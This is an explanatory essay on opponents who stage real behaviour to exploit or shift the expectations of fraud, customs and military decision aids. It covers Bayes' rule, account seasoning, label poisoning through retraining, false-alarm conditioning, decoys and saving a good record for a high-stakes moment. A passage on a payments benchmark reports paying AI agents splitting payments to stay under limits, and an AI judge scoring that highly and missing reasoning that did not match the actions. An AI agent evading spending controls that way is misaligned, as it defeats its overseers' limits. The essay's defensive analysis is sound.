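# Opponents who stage what a model expects: reasoning when base rates may be manufactured

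## How a model's expectations become a target

Banks, online platforms and armies use statistical models to help people decide which payments, posts or movements deserve attention. These models learn from past data how often events happen and which ones tend to occur together. An opponent who knows or guesses those patterns can imitate them, for example by behaving like an ordinary customer until they pass for one and then attacking. The model can then give the wrong answer even if every record of that behaviour is accurate.

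A 2017 bank fraud followed this course. According to *Korean national sentenced to 2 years and 9 months in prison* (2023), a press release from the IRS, the US tax authority, a group altered a real South Korean passport to carry a new photograph and name, opened bank accounts with it, paid in a little cash and left the accounts alone. Once they thought the bank would let them withdraw money against a cheque before it cleared, they paid in cheques from another account that did not hold the money, and took out cash. The group tried to take $466,318 in all, and banks lost $273,800. The passport was forged, but the bank's records correctly showed how long the accounts had existed and that nothing bad had happened on them.

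The Federal Reserve's *What's New With New Account Fraud?* describes criminals who wait longer, sometimes months or even years after opening an account. In the meantime, they sometimes "season" it with small deposits and next-day withdrawals.

### Bayes' rule in counts of people

A *decision aid* is a model whose output (a score, label, forecast or recommendation) people or other software act on. Even a simple rule counts, such as one that releases funds sooner for older accounts. The 2017 group was counting on a similar rule.

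The *base rate* is how often something occurs in a stated population. For example, the Federal Reserve cites industry estimates that 1% to 3% of US bank and fintech accounts belong to synthetic identities, which are people fabricated from combinations of personal details. A *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in a particular case, and the base rate is the usual place to start. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

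Suppose a bank has 100,000 account holders and 1,000 of them are fraudsters, which is the low end of that range. (The other figures are invented.) The evidence is six uneventful months on the account. Of the 99,000 honest customers, 80%, or 79,200, have such a record. Past fraudsters were impatient, and only 10% of them had one, which would be 100 of the 1,000 here. So 100 of the 79,300 people with an uneventful record are fraudsters, or 1 in 793. The rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 99 times a likelihood ratio of one eighth are odds of 1 to 792, or 1 in 793.

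Now the fraudsters learn that the bank relaxes after six quiet months, and 90% of them stay quiet for that long. The bank has 900 fraudsters among 80,100 uneventful accounts, or 1 in 89. Its aid, fitted to earlier, less patient fraudsters, still gives 1 in 793. There are still 1,000 fraudsters, so the base rate has not changed. But the likelihood ratio has risen from one eighth to nine eighths, so a quiet history is now very weak evidence of fraud.

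*Tide* (2026), a generator of synthetic data for money-laundering research, deliberately gives its fraudulent accounts a history that is statistically indistinguishable from an honest account's, so that a classifier cannot identify them simply by their missing activity. The likelihood ratio of that history is therefore 1, and observing it leaves the prior odds of fraud unchanged.

Real aids weigh many pieces of evidence at once. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, treats the pieces as independent of each other within each class, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write it this way, with + for malicious, − for innocent and xᵢ for each measured feature:

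log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

The first term on the right is the prior, and each of the others is a log likelihood ratio. An opponent can alter the features by behaving differently and the prior by changing the population from which the bank estimates it.

### Where a deployed model holds its expectations

Few aids store their priors in one labelled place. A *learned expectation* is any regularity a model has picked up from data and uses as a prior, whether or not anyone has written it down as a number.

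The easiest expectation to find is an explicit class frequency, such as the share of fraud in the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes how a classifier's probabilities lean towards the old share when that share changes in use but each class looks the same as before. If the true base rate at the example bank were 3%, and fraudsters were as impatient as before, 1 in 260 of the uneventful accounts would be fraudulent, but an aid trained on data with 1% fraud would still report 1 in 793.

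Many systems also keep a baseline for each user or device. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for AI agents that pay for services without a person confirming each payment, gave every simulated agent a limit of between 2.5 and 12 times its own typical spend, so a 5-cent payment could exceed one agent's limit and be normal for another. Suppose an agent typically pays 0.7 cents, the median that Srivastava and Paul measured, and software infers a limit of five times that, or 3.5 cents. If a seller gradually raises the typical payment to 1.4 cents, the limit rises to 7 cents and a 5-cent charge now goes through. Srivastava and Paul warn that "a patient counterparty" can shift a baseline in this way. But their detectors, with thresholds fitted to each agent's own spending, flagged 89% of the sessions in which payments ratcheted upwards, though there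 were only 26 such sessions.

A model trained on sequences of events learns expectations about order and timing that nobody has chosen. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) trains a model on payment histories and then examines how its internal representations arrange 2,880 annotated histories. Fast retries after a rejected payment dominated one region, where 95.6% of follow-up attempts stayed with the same merchant and the median gap was 4.8 minutes, against 70.7% and 22.8 hours for attempts well outside it. Histories of account warming, in which someone builds a routine-looking history on an account before misusing it, lay mostly elsewhere, with some overlap. Because the plot groups these histories with legitimate ones that resemble them, it is evidence that the model separates rapid retries from slow accumulation, but not that it can distinguish account warming from similar legitimate activity.

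A language model's expectations are harder to identify. It has a default reading of a situation, which it uses when nothing in the text contradicts it. For example, it reads a message with an order number and a delivery date as a purchase. Srivastava and Paul come close to testing this. They had a language model judge the reasoning that paying agents gave for their actions, and it gave a score of 0.95 to an agent's open statement that it would split a payment to stay under a limit. When the reasoning claimed one thing and the payment did another, the judge caught 5% of cases, no better than the 13.3% of clean sessions it flagged by mistake. But it saw only the reasoning, so it could not check a plausible story against the payment. The result is better evidence about what an operator should show such a judge than about how credulous the model is.

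### Staging

*Staging* means producing real behaviour or records to fit what a model expects, as the dormant accounts of 2017 did, or to shift it, as the seller does by raising an agent's typical payment.

Much of the research on deceiving models concerns altered inputs rather than staged events. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) gives the standard form of an adversarial example: the attacker looks for a change δ to an input x, with a cost c(δ) no greater than a budget ε, that brings the model's output for x + δ as close as possible to a chosen target. In image recognition, δ can be pixel noise too faint for a person to notice, so a person still recognizes the picture correctly while the model misreads it. By contrast, a human auditor who read a staged account line by line would probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the model. Training a model to ignore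 faint noise doesn't protect it against a staged history, because the events in that history happened as recorded.

This distinction does not appear in the mathematics. Vorobeychik points out that the same optimisation problem describes university applicants facing an admissions algorithm. They are the stock example in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response to the rule. Applicants can misreport a feature, or they can pay for test preparation and raise a score that a neutral third party then reports accurately. Staging resembles paid preparation in that the measured value is true. But an applicant may have learned something from the course, whereas a fraudster is no more honest after six quiet months. The error in a staged case lies in the inference from the behaviour to the intention behind it.

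Tampering with stored data is different again. In a poisoning attack, as Vorobeychik describes it, the attacker changes the training set by flipping labels or inserting data points. Some credit fraud similarly corrupts the records that lenders consult. In one scheme that the US Department of Justice prosecuted, sham companies sent credit bureaus false credit histories for invented people. The repayments in those files had never taken place, and an investigator could in principle have discovered that. FinCEN's *Identity Thief Receives Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, a short case report from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes a man with 20 fake identities who made regular payments on some of his cards until the limits rose, then spent up to the limit and abandoned the accounts. Those payments were real, so a check would have confirmed them.

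The distinction blurs once a model is retrained on data collected while it was in use. At the end of the six months, the bank labels the 900 patient fraudsters honest because they have stolen nothing yet. The other 100 have already stolen. The new training set therefore labels only 100 of 100,000 customers as fraudsters, a base rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. All 80,100 uneventful histories are labeled honest, so a model trained on this data will treat an uneventful history as close to proof of innocence. Nobody has tampered with the database, and the labels accurately describe the first six months, but 900 of them misclassify the customer.

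This counts as poisoning because of its timing. Vorobeychik likewise classes changes to a network's data as poisoning when they are made before learning. Older work on security evaluation is more specific. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) has the analyst state, separately for training data and for data in use, whether the attack alters the class frequencies and whether it alters what each class looks like. At the bank, retraining carries both kinds of change into the training data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) adds the share of each class that the adversary controls. Here that is 900 of the 99,900 customers labelled honest, or 0.9%, which is small enough to overlook even though it includes all the fraudsters who have yet to strike. It still makes sense to call the case staging, because a search for altered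 or corrupted records would find none.

### Missed threats and false alarms

The fraudster with the quiet account wants a missed threat, in which a malicious case passes as ordinary. Dalvi and colleagues' formal model covers only that error. Its adversary can disguise malicious cases as innocent ones but cannot alter innocent cases.

Some opponents want the reverse, which is for the aid to treat an ordinary case as malicious. A shopkeeper's rival might use stolen cards to make small purchases at the shop until the payment processor suspends it. The purchases are real and correctly recorded, but the conclusion about the shopkeeper is wrong. Other opponents may care little which case sets off the alarm, as long as somebody has to look at it. Srivastava and Paul put the cost of one human review at 143 times the median payment in their data, or about a dollar to examine seven tenths of a cent.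 At that price, an opponent can exhaust a review team with payments that are merely odd.

An opponent can also pursue the two aims in sequence. An operator worn down by false alarms raises the alarm threshold and then misses a threat that the old setting would have caught. Anyone assessing an aid therefore has to consider both errors, even where only a missed threat would do direct harm.

### The assumption that fails

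Dalvi and colleagues, who treat detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary, pointed out in 2004 that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data miner's actions do not affect how the data is generated. This assumption is harmless in weather forecasting, because a forecast does not change the rain. In fraud detection, spam filtering and surveillance, the people being observed have a reason to find out which behavior the model scores favorably, and accuracy measured on past data shows only how well the model worked on people who had not yet found out.

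Letting the model adapt over time does not fix this by itself. Methods for *concept drift*, meaning change in the process behind the data, allow that process to vary, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. At the example bank, the change depended only on the classifier: the share of fraudsters with uneventful histories rose from 10% to 90% because the aid gave weight to such histories. If the bank had ignored these histories, the fraudsters would have had no reason to wait, and the old likelihood ratio of one eighth would still be correct.

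## Listing which expectations an opponent could stage

The example bank went wrong because it relied on six uneventful months, which any fraudster could produce by waiting. The people responsible for an aid can look for such weak points before an opponent does. They list everything the aid relies on and ask four questions about each entry:

- Who produces it?
- Who gains if it is wrong?
- What would it cost an opponent to produce it falsely?
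- Can the opponent see how the aid reacted?

Intelligence analysts have a similar checklist, which the former analyst Randy Pherson devised for judging sources. As The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* summarises it, the analyst considers an opponent's motive, opportunity and means, its past practices, how easily it could manipulate the source, and the evidence itself. Building the inventory means asking much the same questions about every input before any particular case arises.

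### Answering the four questions

A good way to list these expectations is to start from what the opponent wants people to do. The Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a US field manual, teaches planners to work backwards from what the enemy commander should do, to what the commander must believe in order to do it, to what the commander must see. A defender can follow the same steps from the opponent's side. If a fraudster wants the bank to release money early, the bank's decision aid must give the account a low risk score, so the account must look old and quiet.

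People often misjudge who produces an input, because the organisation that keeps a record may not control the events in it. A bank writes the account history, but the customer decides what happens on the account, so the inventory should name the customer as the producer. It should also list who would gain from a false alarm and who would gain from a missed threat.

Estimating an opponent's costs takes the most work. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) estimated the price of changing the inputs to several models. For a detector of fraudulent payments, they estimated that an attacker could change the device type for 10 cents and the email domain for 20 cents, while a different type of payment card would cost about $20 on a criminal marketplace. An attacker with a budget of $10 could therefore change only the device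 and the email, for at most 30 cents. Those changes were enough to reverse 45% of correct classifications, averaged over three kinds of model.

These costs are rough estimates from marketplace prices and hypothetical scenarios. But as Kireev and colleagues point out, a defender needs only a lower bound, because a system that withstands an opponent with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. Researchers can also measure costs in experiments. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes one in which 1,557 people in Kenya received a smartphone app modelled on the lending apps that score borrowers by how they use their phones. The app paid people according to their phone use, and the researchers estimated what it cost them to manipulate that behaviour.

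The cost also depends on whether the opponent needs to raise or lower the input. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) graded the cost of moving 25 inputs to a detector of spam links on Twitter in each direction. The cost was negligible in exactly one direction for 24 of them, and in neither direction for the other. For example, spam links tend to pass through machines scattered around the world, and legitimate ones through machines in one or two countries. A spammer who wants to look legitimate has to obtain machines close together, which is expensive, but lengthening the route costs almost nothing. This input is therefore hard to use for hiding spam but easy to use for setting off false alarms, a difference that an inventory with a single cost per input would miss.

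Kireev and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any case and read the model's score. Most real opponents see less, but a fraudster learns whether a withdrawal went through. The Department of the Army has its planners look for evidence that a deception has reached the enemy's channels and, separately, that the enemy commander is acting on it. Without such feedback, planners may not find out whether the deception has worked until the enemy moves. An opponent who cannot see the aid's reaction also has to act without knowing whether the deception is working.

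### Six patterns of staging

To apply Bayes' rule, an aid must get three values right: the prior odds that a case is malicious, the probability of the evidence if the case is malicious, and the probability of the evidence if the case is harmless. Each pattern below either gives the aid a wrong value for the case at hand or makes a correct value useless.

*Blending in* affects how likely the evidence is in a malicious case. The share of fraudsters with quiet histories rose from 10% to 90%, but the bank's aid kept using 10%.

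An opponent who confirms what the target already believes exploits the target's prior. That prior may be accurate on ordinary days, but the opponent chooses a day when it does not apply. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes how American F-4 fighters over North Vietnam in 1967 copied the radio chatter of the less agile F-105 strike aircraft and carried their jamming pods. The North Vietnamese attacked what they took for the usual F-105s and lost seven aircraft, while the Americans lost none.

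A deception that matches what the opponent already expects needs little evidence to work. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 99 in 100 such flights had been F-105s. Evidence that fits both aircraft equally well leaves the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of F-105s, which is all the Americans needed. To persuade the same defenders that a flight of F-105s was really F-4s, they would have needed evidence 99 times as likely to come from F-4s as from F-105s just to make the odds even. The Department of the Army calls the general rule that it is easier to maintain a belief than to change one Magruder's principle.

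*Conditioning* raises the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a security company's clients have 10 break-ins a year, each of which sets off an alarm, and 90 false alarms. Then 10% of alarms are real. If a gang rattles doors until it has triggered another 900 false alarms, only 10 of the 1,000 alarms are real, or 1%. Every break-in still sets off an alarm, but there are now 11 times as many false alarms, so the odds that an alarm is real fall by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99.

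Whether this helps the gang depends on the company's decision rule. If sending a guard costs $500 and prevents a loss of $20,000, a visit is worth the money when the alarm is more than 2.5% likely to be real. The company therefore sends someone when 10% of alarms are real but not when 1% are, so a rule fitted to the year when the gang rattled doors dismisses the real break-ins too, even though every entry in the alarm log is accurate. If the gang then stops rattling doors, 10% of the next year's 100 alarms will again be real, but the company will ignore all of them until somebody refits the rule. States have also used this tactic. By the Department of the Army's account, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973.

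*Multiplying decoys* also makes suspicious evidence more common among harmless cases, but the decoys appear all at once and overwhelm whoever has to deal with them. Suppose inspectors can check 20 suspicious cases a day. With 10 real threats and 10 harmless cases, they find every threat. If an opponent adds 180 decoys and the inspectors check 20 of the 200 cases at random, they will find one threat on average and miss the other nine. This is true even if the aid accounts for the decoys and correctly gives each case a 5% probability of being a threat. In war, the scarce resource may be ammunition, and Posey and Zesinger note that cheap decoys can draw expensive missiles.

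*Building a good record and then exploiting it* manipulates the prior for one person or account. Many aids update their estimate after each transaction and use the result as the next prior. Suppose an aid has learned that an honest-looking transaction is 80% as likely from a fraudster as from an honest customer, and it treats transactions as independent. Twenty such transactions cut its estimated odds of fraud by a factor of 87. But a fraudster can produce all 20 with a single decision to wait, so they aren't independent. If every fraudster makes that decision, the odds should not fall at all.

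An opponent may also be able to buy a good record. Kireev and colleagues model "credit piggybacking", in which a borrower pays someone with a good credit score to share a credit account. They assume that each purchase closes half the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

*Producing records in bulk* changes what the aid learns about a whole population, including the base rate. If the aid counts each post as independent evidence, one operator with a thousand accounts can supply a thousand seemingly independent reports. The operator can also buy popularity cheaply. Kireev and colleagues priced an extra like or retweet per tweet at 2.5 cents.

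Many actions taken together can have the same effect. Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* surveys models that help rangers plan patrols against poachers. In one common model, the probability that a poacher chooses area i is proportional to e^(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the poacher's expected payoff there given the patrols, and λ measures how strongly poachers favour higher payoffs. Rangers estimate λ from past attacks.

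Suppose the payoffs in two areas are 2 and 1. Rangers who find 73 snares in the better area and 27 in the other will estimate λ at about 1. If a gang sets 46 more snares in the poorer area, the counts become equal and the estimate drops to 0, the value for poachers who choose areas at random and ignore patrols. Rangers who plan on that basis will not expect the gang to move to unpatrolled areas. Kinsey describes research on this kind of deception, in which one attacker skews the estimate for the whole population and then attacks optimally once the defender has chosen a strategy.

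### A short inventory for a port

Suppose a port uses an aid to choose which containers customs officers should open. The aid and its entries are invented.

| Input | Who produces it | Who gains if it is wrong | Cost to produce falsely | Can the opponent see the reaction? | Pattern it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cargo, weight and route | Shipper | Smuggler who wants the container released | Low: copy a common cargo | Yes: officers open or release the container | Blending in |
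| Shipper's past inspections | Shipper, by its conduct | Smuggler who wants fewer inspections | High: a year of legal trade | Yes: inspections become rarer | Earning a good record and spending it |
| Radiation alarm | Scanner, in response to the cargo | Smuggler who wants officers to ignore alarms | Low: ship ceramic tiles, which are slightly radioactive | Yes: officers hold the container | Conditioning |
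| Anonymous tips | Anyone with a telephone | Smuggler who wants officers busy elsewhere, or a rival of the shipper | Very low: a call | Partly: by watching the yard | Multiplying decoys |
| Usual goods and volumes on each route | All shippers on the route | Smuggler whose cargo would otherwise look odd | Medium: many real shipments | Rarely | Producing records in bulk |
| Police briefing on smugglers' routes | Police, from past seizures | Smuggler who uses a different route | Medium: sacrifice a few small loads | Yes: newspapers report seizures | Confirming what the target already believes |

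The rows are starting points, and more than one pattern can apply to an input. Tips, for instance, could also reinforce the police's belief about a route. An input marked "high" in the cost column is not necessarily safe. Kireev and colleagues subtract the attacker's cost from the gain, and the same calculation applies here. If a year of legal trade loses $50,000, it makes no sense as cover for a $20,000 load, but it does for one worth $2 million. If the legal trade makes a profit, the record costs the smuggler nothing.

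The port also needs to know how much the aid relies on inputs that an opponent could stage. Kireev and colleagues measured this by training models with all the changeable inputs blanked out. Accuracy at spotting Twitter bots barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.3%. For payment fraud it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where random guessing scores about 50%. The loan model got most of its advantage over guessing from inputs that an applicant could alter at a price.

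### Usual mistakes

Teams often list only technical inputs. Someone who compiled the port's inventory from its database might include the cargo declarations and the scanner but omit the police briefing, which officers hear at a meeting and use when they set the threshold for a suspicious score. Military planners consider more than sensors. The Department of the Army includes flight plans, port calls and construction requests among the means of deception, and news media among the channels to an enemy commander.

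Training labels are easy to forget for the same reason. Smugglers whom customs has not caught may be labeled as honest shippers, like the patient fraudsters at the bank.

An input that has been reliable so far can still be unsafe. Suppose the port's scanner has been right about 1,000 containers in a row. If errors struck at random, the port could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.3%. But a smuggler chooses which container to tamper with, and may be saving the method for a valuable load, so the calculation does not apply to the next container. The clean record may mean only that nobody has yet had a reason to fool the scanner. The port still has to find out how hard it would be to produce a false reading.

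## Judging when an opponent would spend a good record

A smuggler who can fool the port's scanner may be able to do it only once, because officers who discover the method can fix the scanner. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, analysed the same problem for governments that hold a double agent, a cracked code or a secret weapon. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or wait for a more important event.

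### Waiting for a bigger stake

Axelrod illustrates the problem with a die game. Each round the player rolls, then either pays the number shown, in dollars, and rolls again, or collects twice the number and ends the game. The payment stands for the loss from letting an event pass without using the deception. A player who always collects on the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher wins $8.25 on average, the highest average possible. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for too many rolls before it comes.

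A real deception may survive being used, and it may also go stale while its owner waits. Suppose the opponent acts whenever the stake is at least T, and let p be the chance of such a stake in any round. Let A be the sum of those stakes, each multiplied by its probability, and let B be the same sum for the smaller stakes. If acting earns E times the stake and holding back costs the stake, an average round brings in E·A − B. The deception survives the round if the opponent holds back, and survives with probability q if the opponent acts. A fraction d of its value then carries over to the next round. Its total value V is what it earns now plus what it is worth afterwards:

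V = E·A − B + d(1 − p + pq)V

Solving for V gives:

V = (E·A − B) / [1 − d(1 − p + pq)]

For the die with a threshold of three, E = 2, d = 1, q = 0, A = 3, B = 0.5 and p = 2/3. V is therefore 5.5 / (2/3), or 8.25.

Now suppose the stake is 1 in 90% of rounds, 10 in 9% and 100 in 1%. Acting earns twice the stake, the deception loses 5% of its value each round, and it has a 20% chance of surviving use. (These figures are invented.)

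| When the opponent acts | Average earnings per round | Share of value carried forward | Value of the deception | Value if holding back is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any stake | 5.6 | 0.190 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| At 10 or more | 2.9 | 0.874 | 23.0 | 30.2 |
| Only at 100 | 0.2 | 0.942 | 3.5 | 34.7 |

The opponent does best by letting the small stakes pass and acting at 10, which is worth more than three times as much as acting every time. Waiting for 100 is a poor policy here because behaving well in all the other rounds uses up nearly all the gain. This is an example of the *cost of imitation*, which is what an opponent must spend or give up to fake a piece of evidence. When the cost of imitation is zero, as it nearly is for someone with a dormant bank account, waiting for 100 becomes the best policy. A low cost of imitation therefore gives an opponent a reason to save the deception for a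 bigger prize.

The same figures show why the best policy is a threshold. By acting at stake s instead of holding back, the opponent gains 2s and avoids losing s, a difference of 3s. But it also takes an 80% chance of losing a deception worth 0.95 × 23.0 next round, an expected loss of 17.5. Only the gain grows with the stake, so acting is better than holding back only above a stake of about 5.8. Axelrod proved that a threshold is optimal for this type of model, though it is not necessarily optimal in a broader class where the situation in one round influences the next.

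The *high-stakes moment* is when a deception would help an opponent most, so the opponent may save it for then. This may not be the moment the defender considers most important. As Axelrod points out, a deception about tanks is of little use in a battle fought mainly in the air.

The calculation also assumes that stakes arrive by chance, whatever the opponent does. That fits a spy waiting for a war better than it fits a bank customer, who decides how much to withdraw and only has to wait until the bank allows a large enough transaction.

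### What makes an opponent more patient

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attackers who hold a secret way into a computer system. They left out the cost of holding back and described the attacker's resource by two probabilities. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker does not use it. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does. With G for the average gain from an attack and w for the present worth of a dollar next year, the value is:

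V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

An attacker should wait for higher stakes when Persistence is high. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best thresholds for equally likely stakes of 1 to 6, with w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. If the resource has a Persistence of 0.1, the attacker should use it at any stake, but if its Persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a stake of at least 4. Stealth has the opposite effect. With Persistence fixed at 0.8, raising Stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an attacker has less reason to wait when the resource will probably still be usable afterward.

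A defender can lower both Stealth and Persistence. Better investigation after an attack lowers Stealth, so opponents wait for larger stakes, and the defender's records look cleaner in the meantime. Changing the inputs an aid relies on lowers Persistence, so opponents attack sooner. In the example with stakes of 1, 10 and 100, if the deception lost half its value each round instead of 5%, acting at any stake would be worth 6.2 and waiting for 10 only 5.4. Both measures make the deception less valuable, but a team that judged them by counting attacks would think that better investigation had worked and changing the inputs had failed.

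The spread of the stakes also matters. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with Persistence at 0.8 and Stealth at 0.4, the formula puts the best threshold at the fourth payoff instead of the third. When stakes never vary, an opponent gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who should start using them as soon as they can and continue for as long as they can. A quiet record is therefore better evidence of safety from such opponents than from a government preparing for war.

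Real opponents do not always follow the model. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved this leverage for something bigger. Their other cases fit the model better, but only loosely. They explain China's steady low-level computer espionage by suggesting that its tools had low Persistence or high Stealth, but they measured neither. The model is therefore more useful for working out what a patient opponent would do than for predicting what a particular one will do.

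### Base rates that depend on the stakes

Suppose 5% of the parties an aid deals with are hostile, each can deceive once, and all of them wait for a stake of 10 or more. With the same stakes as before, and before anyone has been caught, deception occurs in none of the rounds with a stake of 1 and in 5% of the others. The average over all rounds is 0.5%. An aid that applies this average to every round overestimates the danger in nine rounds out of ten and underestimates it tenfold in the rest, where mistakes do the most harm.

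A record of good behaviour, however long, is evidence only against opponents who would have acted badly at the stakes it covers. Someone who has been honest in 500 rounds with a stake of 1 is still 5% likely to be hostile, because hostile and honest parties behave identically at that stake. Honesty at a stake of 10 would rule out the opponents in this example, but not an opponent who was waiting for 100.

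This makes the usual way of gaining confidence in a forecast unreliable. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, and adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. Better sensors could do this by recording many more ordinary days, which make the forecast look well tested. Axelrod and Iliev likewise conclude that, in computer security, an organisation should not judge its vulnerability by what it sees when stakes are low or moderate.

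Even very high stakes don't justify concluding that nothing deserves trust, a possibility the sociologist Erving Goffman raised. Axelrod replies that something has to be trusted even then. Sometimes the parties can largely avoid the question by arranging events so that neither side gets an unusually good occasion to cheat. Treaties on troop withdrawals often do this by proceeding in stages of roughly equal importance.

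### Cashing in on credibility

These models assume that the deception will work when the opponent uses it. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) examines how a victim comes to trust the opponent. A decision maker relies on an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend for a while, and Sobel describes the conditions in which it then gains by exploiting that trust.

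In the basic game, a friendly adviser always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes a later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which advisers may have wrong information, so a false statement can be an honest mistake. A hostile adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Most decision aids operate in this noisier setting. Honest shippers, for example, also make mistakes on customs forms.

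Relying on reputation still has advantages. Morris notes that a biased adviser who wants to be believed later gives less biased advice now. Similarly, the port's smuggler ships legal goods in the meantime. But reputation can also distort what honest people say. In one of Morris's examples, a Cold War foreign policy analyst favours better relations with Cuba but does not want to look soft on communism. If the analyst recommends the opposite to protect future influence, the decision maker loses accurate advice from someone who shares the same goals. A system that penalises every unusual act may similarly lead honest customers to hide harmless ones, which would make their records less informative too.

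### A reasoner who knows only averages

An opponent's good record would be harmless if the decision maker knew exactly when hostile people tend to lie. *Towards a theory of deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) models someone who knows only how people behave on average across a group of situations. This person has correct beliefs about those averages and updates by Bayes' rule, but errs by treating different situations as if they were the same.

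One of their examples is the belief that honest people look others in the eye. Suppose half of all people are manipulative and slightly dislike eye contact, so they make it only in the 10% of meetings where they have something to gain. Honest people always make it. An observer who knows these average rates and sees eye contact will put the probability that the person is honest at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. But in a meeting where a manipulative person would have something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the correct probability is still 50%.

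Ettinger and Jehiel relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a situation influences behaviour. The observer takes eye contact as a sign of character and overlooks this person's reason for making it today.

The same mistake can occur over time. Suppose 1,600 senders each send 20 messages, and a receiver learns after each one whether it was true. One fifth of the senders, or 320, are always honest. The other 1,280 are hostile, and the receiver correctly believes they lie half the time on average. The fifth message matters much more than the rest.

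A receiver who knows only this average assumes that hostile senders toss a coin each round to decide whether to lie. One in 16 of them, or 80, would then tell the truth four times in a row. Of the 400 senders with a clean record, 320 would be honest and 80 hostile, and half of the hostile ones, or 40, would lie in round five. The receiver therefore puts the chance of a lie in that round at 40 in 400, or 10%.

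Now suppose that a quarter of the hostile senders, 320 of them, deliberately tell the truth four times and lie in round five. The other 960 still toss a coin, and 60 of them happen to have told the truth so far. Together with the 320 honest senders, that makes 700 with a clean record. All 320 patient senders will lie in round five, along with 30 of the 60, so the true probability of a lie is 350 in 700, or 50%. The receiver's average can still be right, because the patient senders can tell nine more lies in the last 15 rounds and finish with ten in 20.

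A fully rational receiver would avoid this error by learning how hostile senders behave in each round. In the standard equilibrium of the game, both sides know each other's strategies and respond as well as they can. If many senders saved their lie for round five, receivers would distrust that round, and saving the lie would lose its advantage. Hostile senders still use the tactic in equilibrium, but only at a frequency where it gains them no more than lying earlier.

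### What people did in the laboratory

The two economists later had people play this game for money at a laboratory in Paris. Most of the 417 participants were students. In the main version, eight people and two computer programs acted as senders and ten people as receivers. Receivers knew that the programs always told the truth and that human senders lied half the time on average, but they did not know that the human senders earned more when receivers guessed wrong. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

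About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in round five, twice the 14% that the standard equilibrium predicts. This earned them an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who had lied earlier. So many people used the tactic that a receiver was more likely to face a human who was saving a lie for round five than one of the honest programs.

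Receivers' answers in round five implied that they put the chance of a lie after four truths at about 29%. That is more cautious than the 10% in the worked example, but still too trusting. Among the receivers who had seen no lies by then, 57% became steadily more trusting through round five. Another 24% grew more trusting at first but became cautious in round five, and they earned more.

A version of the theory in which a quarter of senders and receivers are fully rational fits these results well. The researchers chose the quarter to match how often senders used the tactic, so the fit for senders is expected. It is better evidence for the theory that roughly the same share fits the receivers. In a variant where only 10% of senders were honest programs, the standard equilibrium predicted that use of the tactic would fall to 7.5%, but 25% of human senders used it. In another, where the fifth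 round counted ten times as much, 19% used it. This was close to the 18% that the standard equilibrium predicted, but the equilibrium also predicted a rise from the main version, and the share fell.

Knowing the opponent's motives helped people only with practice. In another variant, the researchers told receivers how the human senders earned their money. Senders who saved their lie still scored higher in the first two games, with 375 and 386 points against 298 and 257 for the others, but their advantage was no longer statistically significant from the third game onwards.

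### From students to trained models

The results from these students carry over to a trained model partly because of arithmetic. Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* shows that someone who pools several situations expects their average, weighted by how often each one occurs. Expectations about rare situations therefore come mostly from common ones. A model trained to minimise its average error does the same if its inputs do not distinguish high stakes from low, so a 5% rate of deception at high stakes could become an estimate of 0.5% for every case.

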